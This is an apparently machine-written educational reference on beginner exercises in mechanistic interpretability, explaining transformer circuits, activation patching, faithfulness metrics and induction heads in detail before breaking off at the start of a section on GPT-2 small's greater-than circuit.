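# Induction heads, greater-than, docstrings, toy superposition and Tracr as starter exercises in mechanistic interpretability

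## Small models as practice for interpretability research

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of machine learning research that tries to work out what computation a neural network performs by studying its weights and internal activity. Developers write the training procedure, which adjusts millions or billions of numbers, the weights, until the network does its task well, but training doesn't give them a description of the algorithm the network ends up using. In a 2023 interview on the podcast AXRP, Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, compared the job to recovering the source code of a compiled program.

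According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety A Review* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024), mechanistic interpretability aims at a complete account of a network's computation, possibly as explicit as pseudocode. Other kinds of interpretability are less ambitious, such as studying only inputs and outputs or measuring which words of a prompt mattered most to an answer. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) divides the mechanistic work into three steps: taking the network apart, guessing what each part does, and testing the guess. The paper criticizes researchers for often skipping the last step and presenting hypotheses as conclusions, partly because a true explanation can be hard to tell from a merely plausible one.

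### Why beginners start small

A model with a few layers runs quickly on cheap hardware, so a learner can test an idea, see it fail and try another within minutes. The input and output are readable text, and having few layers between them limits how complicated the computation can be. Some settings also have a known right answer to check against. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) used small models in their own research. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, they analyzed language models with at most two layers, when GPT-3 had 96, and planned to move on to larger models.

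Beginners also need help designing experiments. In *PatchLens*, Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) describe a workshop they ran in which thirteen philosophy graduate students with no background in machine learning research examined the open language model Llama-3.1-8B. Nine of the ten who finished found something potentially interesting on prompts of their own, but they struggled to get from one prompt to an experiment that supported a general claim. A starter exercise removes much of that difficulty because the task, the prompts and the comparison are already provided.

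Nanda has made the fullest case for studying toy language models, which learn from ordinary text as large models do but have only a few layers. He gave two reasons for studying them even though people care about large models. First, small models may contain circuits that recur in big ones, and a researcher who has seen a circuit once will recognise it again. Second, taking small models apart teaches which tools and ways of thinking work, though he was less sure how far those lessons carry over. To make such work easy, he trained and released twelve small models with one to four layers. Each depth comes in three versions: attention-only, with ordinary MLP layers, and with MLP layers that use SoLU, an activation function intended to make individual neurons easier to interpret. About a fifth of the training data was Python code, whose rigid structure gives a learner clear patterns to look for.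 Nanda also wrote TransformerLens, the software library most newcomers use to load these models and edit their internals.

Nanda's best evidence is the induction head, a mechanism for continuing repeated text. Researchers found it in two-layer models and then, as he told AXRP, in every transformer they examined, up to about 13 billion parameters. This is a striking success, but it is only one circuit. Sharkey and colleagues warn that focusing on toy models may lead researchers to favor methods that fail in the larger systems people worry about. They would like the field to have a standard network to study, as biologists have the fruit fly. It would be open, inexpensive, representative and retrainable from different random initializations. They think commonly used models meet only some of these conditions.

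### Inside a transformer

Four of the five cases in this reference concern transformers, the architecture behind modern language models. A transformer first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of roughly 50,000 in the models discussed here. It turns each token into a vector using an embedding matrix, $W_E$. Each position then has a running vector, called the residual stream, and every layer reads from that vector and adds its result to it. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix, $W_U$, converts the vector into one score, called a logit, for each vocabulary entry. The softmax function exponentiates and normalises the logits to give probabilities for the next token.

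Because each layer only adds to the vector it receives, the final vector is the sum of the embedding and everything the layers wrote, and a researcher can ask how much each term contributed to a given logit. The difference between two logits equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so it measures how much more probable the model makes "Rome" than "Paris".

Each layer normally has attention heads, which move information between positions, and an MLP, which then processes each position separately. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, has twelve layers with twelve heads each, for a total of 144 heads and twelve MLPs.

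An attention head has four weight matrices. At each position $i$ it computes a query $W_Q x_i$, a key $W_K x_i$ and a value $W_V x_i$ from the residual stream vector $x_i$. It scores an earlier position $j$ by the dot product of the query at $i$ with the key at $j$, and a softmax over all positions up to $i$ turns the scores into attention weights $A_{ij}$. The head cannot draw on later positions. It then averages the values using those weights and multiplies by an output matrix:

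$$A_{ij} = \text{softmax}_j\left(x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x_j\right), \qquad h(x)_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_V\, x_j$$

Real code also divides the scores by a constant. In these formulas, $W_Q$ and $W_K$ appear only as a product, and so do $W_O$ and $W_V$. Elhage and colleagues base their method on these two products, $W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K$, which determines where the head attends, and $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$, which determines what it copies from there. Multiplying in the embedding and unembedding gives the full QK circuit, $W_E^\top W_{QK} W_E$, and the full OV circuit, $W_U W_{OV} W_E$. Both are tables with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. The sizes below are for a model with twelve heads of 64 dimensions each, a typical choice in their paper.

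| Matrix | Shape | Role |
|---|---|---|
| $W_E$ | 768 × 50,000 | token to residual stream |
| $W_U$ | 50,000 × 768 | residual stream to logits |
| $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$ | 64 × 768 | residual stream to query, key, value |
| $W_O$ | 768 × 64 | head's result back to residual stream |
| $W_{QK}$, $W_{OV}$ | 768 × 768, rank at most 64 | where to attend, what to copy |
| full QK circuit | 50,000 × 50,000 | how much one token attends to another |
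| full OV circuit | 50,000 × 50,000 | how attending to a token changes each logit |

The split between the QK and OV circuits explains some odd mistakes. Suppose a one-layer model needs to complete both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" with a single head. The QK circuit makes "in" and "at" attend back to "keep", and the OV circuit makes "keep" raise the logits of "mind" and "bay". But the OV circuit's output doesn't depend on which word is attending, so the head also makes "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. Elhage and colleagues often found errors of this kind in their one-layer models by reading the weights.

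Reading weights gets harder quickly. A full circuit has about 2.5 billion entries, and for heads beyond the first layer the token tables give only a partial description, because a later head can use an earlier head's output in its query, key or value. This is called composition. MLP layers are harder still. An MLP layer projects the residual stream into a wider space, usually four times as wide, applies a nonlinear function to each neuron, and projects back down. Because of the nonlinearity, the layer can't be collapsed into one matrix product. Many neurons also respond to several unrelated things, which researchers often attribute to superposition, the packing of more features into a space than it has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues wrote that they had made little progress on MLP layers and left them out, which is why attention-only transformers are so common in teaching material.

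### Testing a claim on two prompts

When a model's weights are too complex to interpret directly, researchers intervene on the model as it runs and observe the output. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain the options in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, using the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The measure is the logit of "Rome" minus the logit of "Paris". For example, this difference might be +4 on the Colosseum prompt and −4 on the Louvre prompt.

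Ablation removes one component's contribution. Zero ablation replaces a head's output with zeros, and mean ablation replaces it with the head's average output over many prompts. If the +4 collapses, the head mattered, but the result doesn't show what information it carried. The head might have carried the fact that the text is in English, that a place name should come next, or that this landmark is in Rome, and zeroing it removes all of these together.

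Activation patching is more selective. The researcher runs the Louvre prompt, saves the head's output, then substitutes it for the head's output on the Colosseum prompt. Both prompts are in English and are completed by a location, so the swap changes only what depends on the landmark. A drop from +4 to −1 would show that the head carries much of that difference. The prompts should line up token for token, which takes some care because tokenization varies. Lincroft and colleagues note that one Llama model uses four tokens for "Colosseum".

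The direction of the swap matters because the two directions can give different results. Copying activations from the Louvre run into the Colosseum run, called noising, shows which activations are necessary for the output "Rome". Copying the other way, called denoising, shows which are sufficient to restore it. If the answer depends on two heads working together, noising either one breaks the behaviour, but denoising only one does nothing. If either head is enough alone, denoising either one restores the answer, but noising only one does nothing. Researchers have found this kind of redundancy in real models, where backup heads take over part of a pattern when another head is removed, making the removed head look less important than it was.

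Patching a late layer also gives only limited evidence about where a model looks up a fact. Lincroft and colleagues copied the layer-20 state at the word "Tower" from a run on an Eiffel Tower prompt into the same layer of a run on the Colosseum prompt, and the prediction changed from "Rome" to "Paris". This shows that the layer-20 state was enough to redirect the answer, but not that layer 20 looked anything up, because that state already reflects the computation of every layer below it.

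Once a researcher has a list of components that seem to matter, the list becomes a claimed circuit, and the usual test of a circuit is faithfulness. One keeps the circuit, ablates everything else, and sees how much of the behaviour survives. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) gives a common formula, in which $m$ is the measure averaged over prompts, $C$ the circuit, $M$ the whole model, and $\varnothing$ the model with everything ablated:

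$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

A perfect circuit scores 1. In the example, ablating everything with Louvre activations gives a logit difference of −4. If the circuit alone reaches +2, it scores 6/8, or 75%. Another common definition divides the circuit's logit difference by the full model's, which gives the same circuit a score of 50%.

This problem occurs in published work. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, re-tested the best-studied circuit in GPT-2 small, which completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with "Mary". Its discoverers had reported a faithfulness score of 87%. Ablating connections between components instead of whole components pushed the median well above 100%. Using activations from another prompt instead of averages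 lowered the score, as did ablating at every token position. Miller and colleagues also compared the methods of seven earlier studies, including the greater-than and docstring work, and found that no two were the same. They concluded that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. Under zero ablation the circuit has to both produce a name and pick the right one, whereas under mean ablation it only has to pick the right one, because the rest of the model handles the first part.

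A faithfulness score above 100% does not show that a circuit is right either. Some heads make the correct answer less likely, and a circuit that leaves them out will outperform the full model without resembling it. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that locate circuits, therefore uses separate scores for how much performance a circuit retains and how closely it matches the full model. Faithfulness scores can mislead even when the ablation method is fixed. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026), researchers edited known circuits to make rivals of equal size. Some rivals scored higher on faithfulness than the known mechanism but reproduced substantially less of the model's behaviour on new data. Faithfulness scores are useful, but they need to be reported with their ablation method, and they cannot replace knowing the true mechanism.

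### Four kinds of small setting

How far a learner can know the right answer depends on where the network came from.

Induction heads and the docstring circuit come from tiny models trained on real text. Induction heads are usually studied in a two-layer attention-only transformer. The docstring circuit, which predicts the next argument name in a Python function's documentation, was found in a four-layer one. Both models learned their algorithms during training, so a learner has no known algorithm to check an explanation against. But the models are small enough that a learner can compare predictions from the weights with the results of patching.

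The greater-than circuit produces one behaviour of a small pretrained model. Given a sentence about a war that lasted "from 1732 to 17", GPT-2 small favours two-digit endings above 32. The model also has MLP layers and many other behaviours, so the researcher has to isolate the components responsible for this one. The evidence for such a circuit comes largely from interventions and shares their weaknesses.

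Toy models of superposition use synthetic data. Each input is a list of random numbers, mostly zeros, which a very small network has to compress into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct. The researcher defines the features and can change how rare or important they are. The network's arrangement of them still depends on training, but with two hidden dimensions the researcher can plot it.

Tracr is a compiler that turns a program into transformer weights without training. The program is written in RASP, a small language whose operations match what transformer layers can compute. Compiled models are the only kind of the four with full ground truth, and *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) lists Tracr among the environments that make exact recovery of a circuit easier to test. They are less realistic, though, because a trained network might not do the same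 task in the same way.

The best-known exercises besides these five are modular addition, indirect object identification (the John-and-Mary task above) and Othello-playing models. A small transformer learns to do modular addition with a Fourier transform. The Othello models train on lists of moves and come to encode the state of the board in their activations.

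## Induction heads in a two-layer attention-only transformer

An induction head is an attention head that helps a transformer repeat earlier text. When "Mrs" appears again after "Mrs Dursley", the head attends to the token that followed the earlier "Mrs" and raises that token's logit. The usual shorthand is [A][B] … [A] → [B]. Elhage and colleagues discovered these heads in two-layer attention-only transformers, after working through models with no attention layers and with one. Learners usually follow the same order because it shows why the second layer is necessary.

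### From lookup tables to composition

A zero-layer transformer embeds a token with $W_E$ and immediately unembeds it with $W_U$. If $t_i$ is the one-hot vector for the token at position $i$, the logits for the next token are $W_U W_E\, t_i$. No information moves between positions, so the model can learn only bigram statistics, which are how often each token follows the current one (for example, how often "Obama" follows "Barack"). Every larger transformer also contains this direct path, which fills in bigram statistics that the layers miss.

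One attention layer adds a term for each head $h$:

$$\text{logits}_i = W_U W_E\, t_i + \sum_h \sum_{j \le i} A^h_{ij}\; W_U W^h_{OV} W_E\, t_j$$

In the second term, the head attends from position $i$ to an earlier position $j$, and the full OV circuit converts the token at $j$ into changes to the logits. Each head therefore stores skip-trigrams, patterns of the form "A … B C" in which an earlier A and a current B make C more likely. Elhage and colleagues think people can understand such a model as they would a large database, whose workings are clear but which holds far too many entries for anyone to keep in mind.

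"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" reports that 10 of the 12 heads in its one-layer model appear to copy, judging by the eigenvalues of each head's full OV circuit. A positive eigenvalue means that some combination of tokens raises the logits of that same combination. The eigenvalues also add up to the sum of the matrix's diagonal, which records how much each token raises its own logit. This is strong evidence of copying but not proof, because a matrix can have only positive eigenvalues and still lower some tokens' own logits.

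A one-layer model can't copy freely, though, because apart from position its attention scores depend only on the two tokens involved. To continue "A B … A" with B, a head needs a QK entry that already makes A attend to B. The model can store such entries for pairs that are common in its training data. For example, the tokenizer keeps "Ralph" whole after a space but splits it into "R" and "alph" elsewhere, and Elhage and colleagues found heads that attend from "R" to an earlier whole "Ralph" and predict "alph". The model has no such entry to use for two tokens that never appeared together in training.

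Heads in the second layer can use what the first layer wrote. In Q-composition and K-composition, an earlier head's output enters a later head's query or key and changes where the later head attends. In V-composition it enters the value, so the later head passes along information that the earlier head already moved. Two heads connected this way act as a "virtual attention head", whose attention pattern is the product of their two patterns. To see whether virtual heads mattered, Elhage and colleagues ran their two-layer model several times with its attention patterns frozen, limiting how many heads in a row information could pass through. Virtual heads had only a small effect on the loss, so the researchers concluded that the direct path and the individual heads, especially those in the second layer, matter most for understanding such a model. Because the attention patterns were frozen, the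 test could not measure Q-composition or the K-composition that induction heads depend on.

### How two heads copy a sequence

Suppose token A is at position $p$, token B is at $p+1$, and A appears again at a later position $t$. Let $e_A$ and $e_B$ be their embeddings.

The first layer contains a previous-token head, which attends from each position to the one before it. At position $p+1$ it copies information about A into the residual stream, alongside the embedding of B:

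$$x_{p+1} = e_B + W^{(1)}_{OV}\, e_A$$

The induction head is in the second layer. At position $t$ it builds its query from $x_t$, which contains $e_A$. It scores position $p+1$ by computing $x_t^\top W^{(2)}_{QK}\, x_{p+1}$, and multiplying this out gives several terms, including

$$e_A^\top\, W^{(2)}_{QK}\, W^{(1)}_{OV}\, e_A$$

This term is called K-composition because the first head's output enters the second head's key. It is a diagonal entry of the matrix $W_E^\top W^{(2)}_{QK} W^{(1)}_{OV} W_E$, which has a row for every possible current token and a column for every token that might precede the attended position. If the diagonal entries are large, any token will attend to the position just after an earlier copy of itself. This matrix covers the whole vocabulary, so the second head can match pairs that never occurred in training. The head doesn't attend much to the first A, because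 the key there carries information about the token before A.

The induction head's OV circuit then reads the $e_B$ part of $x_{p+1}$ and writes $W^{(2)}_{OV}\, e_B$ at position $t$. If $W_U W^{(2)}_{OV} W_E$ also has a large diagonal, this vector raises the logit of B. When the current token has not appeared earlier, the head attends to the first token in the text and contributes almost nothing.

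Elhage and colleagues compared this account with the weights of a trained model. To measure K-composition between two heads, they divided the size of $W^{(2)}_{QK} W^{(1)}_{OV}$ by the sizes of its two factors, then subtracted the value expected for random matrices. Their published diagram showed one previous-token head feeding the keys of several second-layer heads, and negligible other composition. They later found a bug in their matrix library, and the corrected diagram shows more composition, including two induction heads that also rely on a first-layer head attending to the last several tokens. The previous-token head is as important as before, but the real circuit is more complicated than the derived one.

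They also checked the eigenvalues of the two matrices that should have large diagonals. Every induction head had strongly positive eigenvalues in both. This prediction could have failed even though they had picked these heads for their strong K-composition, because a product of matrices can be large without having mostly positive eigenvalues.

### Writing the weights by hand

In exercises published alongside the 2021 paper on the Transformer Circuits Thread, the website for Anthropic's interpretability research, the reader writes out the weights of attention heads so that no step is left vague. The warm-up builds a virtual attention head in a 16-dimensional residual stream, using two heads that each copy four dimensions from the previous token. The second head copies three dimensions of ordinary content and one that the first head had already filled from the token before that. Together, the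 heads carry one dimension of information from two tokens back, which uses an eighth of their combined capacity.

The next exercise builds an induction head that doesn't use a previous-token head at all. It uses pointer arithmetic, which requires the model to add a position embedding to each token. The embedding represents position $n$ by pairs $(\cos \alpha n, \sin \alpha n)$ at several frequencies $\alpha$. Moving forward one position is then a rotation:

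$$\begin{pmatrix} \cos\alpha & -\sin\alpha \\ \sin\alpha & \cos\alpha \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} \cos\alpha n \\ \sin\alpha n \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} \cos\alpha(n+1) \\ \sin\alpha(n+1) \end{pmatrix}$$

The first head attends from the second A to the first A by matching their content. Since every token also matches itself, the reader has to add a penalty for attending to the current position. The head then copies the first A's position embedding into spare dimensions at the second A, as a pointer. The later head's query rotates the pointer forward by one step and matches it against the position embeddings in the keys. The later head therefore attends to B and copies it as before.

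| | Previous-token version | Pointer-arithmetic version |
|---|---|---|
| First head attends | from B to the first A | from the second A to the first A |
| First head copies | which token A is | where the first A is |
| Second head uses this in its | key (K-composition) | query (Q-composition) |
| Extra requirement | none | positions that values can read |

Some models, such as those with rotary attention, can't use the pointer version because position information isn't available to a head's values, so the first head has no position embedding to copy. In the last exercise, the reader writes the previous-token version for such models. GPT-2 does add positions to its residual stream, and *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) reported evidence that it uses pointer arithmetic. A learner who moves from a toy model to GPT-2 small may therefore find the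 same behaviour produced by a different mechanism. Patching can distinguish the two. Replacing the first head's output at B alone should break the previous-token version, and replacing it at the second A alone should break the pointer version.

### The test on repeated random tokens

The standard exercise is to generate a string of random tokens, repeat it, and compare the model's loss on the two halves. The loss at a position is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token, measured in nats. With a vocabulary of 50,000, no model can average less than $\ln 50{,}000 \approx 10.8$ nats on the first half. A model with working induction heads should do much better on the second half, from its second token onward. The first token of the second half is as hard to predict as those in the first half, because nothing indicates that the string is about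 to repeat.

Random tokens make this a demanding test because knowing which words go together doesn't help. They also make matches almost unambiguous. In a string of 50 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 50,000, the chance that any token occurs twice is only about 1 in 40, but in an English passage a word like "the" may be followed by a dozen different words. When Elhage and colleagues fed their two-layer model a random string repeated three times, the induction heads attended where the theory predicted.

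In a plot of the attention weights, with the current position on one axis and the attended position on the other, an induction head appears as a diagonal stripe. For a string of 50 tokens, the stripe lies 49 positions back, because the head attends to the token after the earlier copy. A previous-token head has a stripe one position back. The induction score turns this picture into a number. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, averaged it over 1,000 random strings. For a string $r_1 \dots r_{50}$ and its repeat $r'_1 \dots r'_{50}$, the score of head $h$ is

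$$S(h) = \frac{1}{50}\sum_{i=1}^{50} A^h_{\,r'_i \to r_{i+1}}$$

where $r_{51}$ stands for the first token of the repeat. A head that always attends to the right token scores 1. In *Reading Without a Reader* (2026), researchers reported the best induction head in each of eight small open models. The scores ranged from 0.869 to 0.978, against about 0.011 expected by chance.

Attention patterns alone don't show that the two heads work together, so the next step is to ablate the previous-token head. If the derivation is right, the induction head loses the information in its keys, the stripe fades, and loss on the second half rises. A more careful test is to record the induction head's attention pattern first and keep it fixed during the ablation. The model should then still copy, because the previous-token head only affects where the induction head attends.

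Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues ran a similar test on a two-layer attention-only model in *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024). Each input contained two labelled images of handwritten characters, then a third image from one of the same two classes. The labels changed at random between sequences, so the model had to find the matching image and copy its label. The researchers removed the first layer's direct contribution to the output but kept the second layer's attention patterns and values unchanged. Accuracy fell by only 0.01 percentage points, to 99.98%. This suggests that the first-layer heads in the trained model contributed to accuracy through what they supplied to the second layer.

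Ablating one head may still reveal very little. Singh and colleagues' model had three previous-token heads, each able to support at least one of the strongest induction heads by itself. The induction heads were also redundant. Removing the strongest one lowered accuracy by about 1 percentage point, and removing any other had almost no effect. Yet the model was about 98% accurate when the strongest head was the only second-layer head left on. Removing heads one at a time could therefore suggest that none of them matters much, so a learner should also try keeping only one.

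### Do induction heads explain in-context learning?

In-context learning is a model's ability to use earlier text to make better predictions without changing its weights. Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads might account for most of it, even in large models. They measured in-context learning as the loss at the 500th token minus the loss at the 50th, averaged over many texts. A more negative score means the model benefits more from the extra text.

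"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" analysed 34 models during training and ablated heads more than 50,000 times. The small models had one to six layers, some with MLPs and some without, and were trained on about 10 billion tokens, with 200 snapshots each. The larger models had 13 million to 13 billion parameters, but only 14 or 15 snapshots each.

Olsson and colleagues found that every model with more than one layer, but no one-layer model, went through a sudden "phase change" early in training. Before it, the loss at the 500th token was less than 0.15 nats lower than at the 50th. Afterwards it was about 0.4 nats lower, which means the model gave the correct token roughly 1.5 times as much probability at the later position. Induction heads formed during the same period, and the loss curve had a visible bump. The change occurred at about 2.5 to 5 billion training tokens in the main analysis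 and at 1 to 3 billion for the small models.

Predictions for individual words changed as one would expect from copying. On the opening of a Harry Potter novel, the models became better at completing "Dursleys" once the name had appeared, but worse at predicting "Potter" in the first mention of "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" earlier in the text.

The timing is suggestive, but two things can develop together without one causing the other. Olsson and colleagues therefore changed the architecture so that even one layer could form an induction head. In their "smeared key" models, each head's key was a learned mixture of the current token's key and the previous token's:

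$$k'_j = \sigma(\alpha)\, k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\, k_{j-1}$$

Here $\alpha$ is a number learned during training and $\sigma(\alpha)$ lies between 0 and 1. The mixture serves the same function as the previous-token head. One-layer models with smeared keys went through the phase change, and two-layer models went through it earlier than usual. This is good evidence that matching on the previous token is enough to produce the phase change, though larger models could also use other mechanisms.

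Ablations gave the strongest causal evidence. Removing induction heads from small attention-only models eliminated nearly all in-context learning. Attention heads are the only components in these models apart from the direct path, so the benefit from context must essentially be the sum of their contributions. In models with MLPs, some of that benefit could come from interactions between attention and MLP layers, which makes ablations harder to interpret. The researchers had no ablations for their full-scale models. They rated the claim that induction heads provide most in-context learning as strongly supported for small attention-only models, moderately supported by causal evidence for small models with MLPs, and supported only by correlations for large models.

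They also described a plausible alternative, that the phase change may be the point at which a model first learns to compose layers. Induction heads would then appear at the same time as other kinds of composition, which might contribute more to in-context learning in a large model.

Oddly, a two-layer model and a 13-billion-parameter model had nearly the same score on this measure after the phase change. The larger model was better at every position, but it gained most of its advantage within the first ten tokens. Because the score subtracts the loss at token 50, it doesn't count any help a model gets from those early tokens.

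Olsson and colleagues found signs that induction heads in large models do more than copy. One head in their 13-billion-parameter model matched words across English, French and German sentences. Another, in an invented classification task, put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the same type as the current one. Both heads also passed the test on random tokens. The researchers suggested that these heads perform a looser kind of induction, in which the earlier A and B only need to resemble the current ones.

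### Why the circuit forms suddenly

An induction head needs several parts, and a part is of little use without the rest. Singh and colleagues illustrated this with a toy problem in which training has to find three vectors, $a$, $b$ and $c$, whose product matches a target:

$$L = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j,k}\left(a^*_i b^*_j c^*_k - a_i b_j c_k\right)^2$$

When all three vectors start near zero, changing one barely affects the product, so the loss stays flat. As each vector grows, improving the others reduces the loss more, and the loss drops quickly. If two are already correct, the third improves smoothly from the beginning.

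Singh and colleagues then looked for the equivalent parts of the induction circuit using a method they called clamping, which holds chosen activations at their ideal values throughout training while the network learns the rest. They identified three parts. One attends to the previous token and copies it forward, another matches the induction head's query with the right key, and a third copies the answer to the output. When they clamped everything except the copying to the output, the loss fell smoothly from the start. When they clamped everything except the matching, the loss curve was also much smoother than in ordinary training.

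Singh and colleagues found that learning to copy could also delay the formation of induction heads. Earlier work had concentrated on matching, and many researchers assumed that copying was easy to learn. The model took longer to learn matching when there were more image classes, and longer to learn copying when there were more labels. They suggested that a larger vocabulary could therefore delay induction heads in language models, but they did not test this on language.

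Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, studied a still simpler task using a modified transformer. They proved that training stays within a 19-dimensional part of the parameter space, and found that three of those dimensions account for the emergence of the induction head. The time the head takes to emerge grows with the square of the context length.

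Training seems to have a strong tendency to produce induction heads, even when researchers try to prevent them. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) reset the weights of heads that had begun to show induction, and the model ended up with more induction heads than in an ordinary run.

### Few-shot learning and function-vector heads

In-context learning also commonly means few-shot learning, where a prompt gives several examples of a task, such as words paired with their antonyms, and the model has to answer a new case. Researchers often assumed that induction heads drove this as well. Yin and Steinhardt tested the assumption on 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters by comparing induction heads with function-vector heads, whose outputs represent the task that the examples demonstrate.

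To find function-vector heads, they averaged each head's output over many prompts for one task, inserted this average into prompts whose example answers had been shuffled, and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose. The top 2% of heads by this score and the top 2% by induction score did not overlap in seven models, and overlapped by 5% to 15% in the others. But the two scores were correlated. A typical function-vector head had a higher induction score than roughly 90% to 95% of the heads in its model.

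This correlation can make ablation results misleading, because removing the top induction heads also removes some heads that carry function vectors. In models above a billion parameters, Yin and Steinhardt found that removing induction heads while keeping the top function-vector heads hurt few-shot accuracy no more than removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads while keeping the top induction heads still caused a large drop, and the difference between the two effects grew with model size.

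By the measure Olsson and colleagues used, however, removing induction heads did more damage than removing function-vector heads in models with more than 345 million parameters, although this difference shrank with scale. Much of the apparent disagreement therefore came from using one name for two abilities that can depend on different heads: making use of repeated text later in a document and inferring a task from examples.

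Some function-vector heads may start out as induction heads. In the Pythia models, a family of open models with published training snapshots, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads had high induction scores early on and lost them later. Yin and Steinhardt found no heads that changed in the other direction. They suspect that learning induction helps models develop the more complex mechanism, though this doesn't explain function-vector heads that never had a high induction score. Another possibility is that function-vector heads combine induction with something else. Pure function-vector heads should then matter less, but removing them still did substantial harm.

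*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) examines models that become deeper during training by copying their own layers, and models that run the same layers repeatedly. Both methods increase reliance on induction heads. Most of the strongest induction heads in the grown model began as copies of earlier ones. Function-vector heads again emerged later.

Induction heads still seem essential for tasks that depend on repeated sequences. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) zeroed every induction head in three models that were predicting synthetic token sequences. The models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance, while the 3-billion-parameter model did much worse but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect, but because those heads were chosen at random,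 this control can't separate induction heads from heads that do both jobs.

### Copying meanings and matching approximately

A word such as "waxwing" may span several tokens, and a model could copy it one token at a time or copy the meaning of the whole word. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) looked for both kinds of copying in four models with about 7 to 8 billion parameters. They patched one head at a time from a prompt with a repeated sequence into a prompt without the repetition. If the patch made the next random token more likely, the head was copying tokens. If it made the second token of an upcoming word more likely before the model had produced the first, the head was probably copying the whole word. The token heads attended to the next token, as the standard account predicts. The other heads, which the paper calls concept heads, attended to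 the end of the next word.

With its token heads ablated, Llama-2-7b failed to copy nonsense but could still translate words and give synonyms. Ablating its concept heads had the opposite effect. The model could still copy ordinary English words after either ablation, because either set of heads could copy them. With the top 32 token heads removed, it paraphrased a sentence it was asked to copy exactly. Llama-3-8b, asked to copy a short Python loop, rewrote it as an equivalent one-line expression. The results for Pythia-6.9b were less clear.

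Feucht and colleagues also patched the concept heads' outputs from a Spanish-to-Italian translation prompt for "child" into a Japanese-to-Chinese prompt, and the model gave the Chinese word for "child". Patching function-vector heads instead changed the language of the answer but kept its meaning. This supports the earlier suggestion that induction can work on abstract content as well as literal tokens. It also shows that the heads responsible often differ from those a learner finds with random strings.

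Even a two-layer model can match contexts that agree only partly. In *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026) studied sequences in which each token depends on the previous $k$ tokens. They built a circuit in which $k$ first-layer heads copy forward the last $k$ tokens, and a second-layer head compares them with the current context. An earlier position gets a weight proportional to $e^{\sum \beta_r}$, where the sum is over the places where the two contexts agree.

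Suppose $k = 2$ and $\beta = 1$ for both places. A full match gets a weight of $e^2 \approx 7.4$ and a half match gets $e \approx 2.7$. If one full match preceded B and two half matches preceded C, the circuit would give B only 58% and C 42%. With $\beta = 5$, B would get about 99%. The textbook induction head is the extreme case of a very large $\beta$. With a smaller value, the circuit can use partial matches when exact ones are rare, as older statistical language models did through smoothing. D'Angelo and colleagues found the predicted behaviour in trained transformers, including standard ones.

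### Induction heads as a first exercise

Induction heads suit beginners because learners can check their understanding in several independent ways. They can derive the circuit, look for it in the weights, predict the attention pattern on text new to the model, and then break the circuit to see whether copying fails. Induction heads also lead to other topics. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, uses them as a case study in three places, covering features, circuits and how models change during training.

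The attention stripe is only part of the mechanism, which is easy to miss. Olsson and colleagues defined an induction head by two properties: it attends to the right token and raises that token's logit. In their models with more than 16 layers, a few heads attended to the right place but lowered the logit. An induction score would still count them as induction heads, so a learner also needs to check the head's output. The two properties can differ widely in strength. The translating head in the 13-billion-parameter model scored 0.85 for matching but only 0.20 for copying.

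A low score can also be misleading, because this kind of score can detect a familiar mechanism but can't establish that a model is unable to copy. In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, researchers penalised models during training for showing the usual attention pattern. The scores fell, but the models still learned to repeat random tokens by reading the information from positions one step away from the ones the test measures.

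Attention-only models can also lead learners to think that attention heads do everything. *Reading Without a Reader* reports that in Pythia-70m, which has MLP layers, zeroing the top induction head reduced a measure of in-context copying by 1.41, while zeroing the MLP in the same layer reduced it by 2.16. The head was clearly involved, but a diagram containing only attention heads would have omitted the MLP, whose removal had a larger effect.

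## The greater-than circuit in GPT-2 small

When a sentence begins "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", the next token should be a number above 32. GPT-2 small nearly always follows this rule, although it was trained only to predict text. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023) traced the behaviour to seven attention heads and four MLP layers. The heads move the start year to the end of the sentence, and the MLPs do the comparison. Unlike induction heads, this circuit therefore can't be studied in a model without MLPs.

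Hanna and Liu did the work in REMIX, a month-long research and training programme that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, first ran in the winter of 2022–23. Variengien, who had helped find the John-and-Mary circuit, supervised them. Redwood wanted to see whether a large group could explain model behaviours in parallel, and to train people it might later hire.

### The task and its prompts

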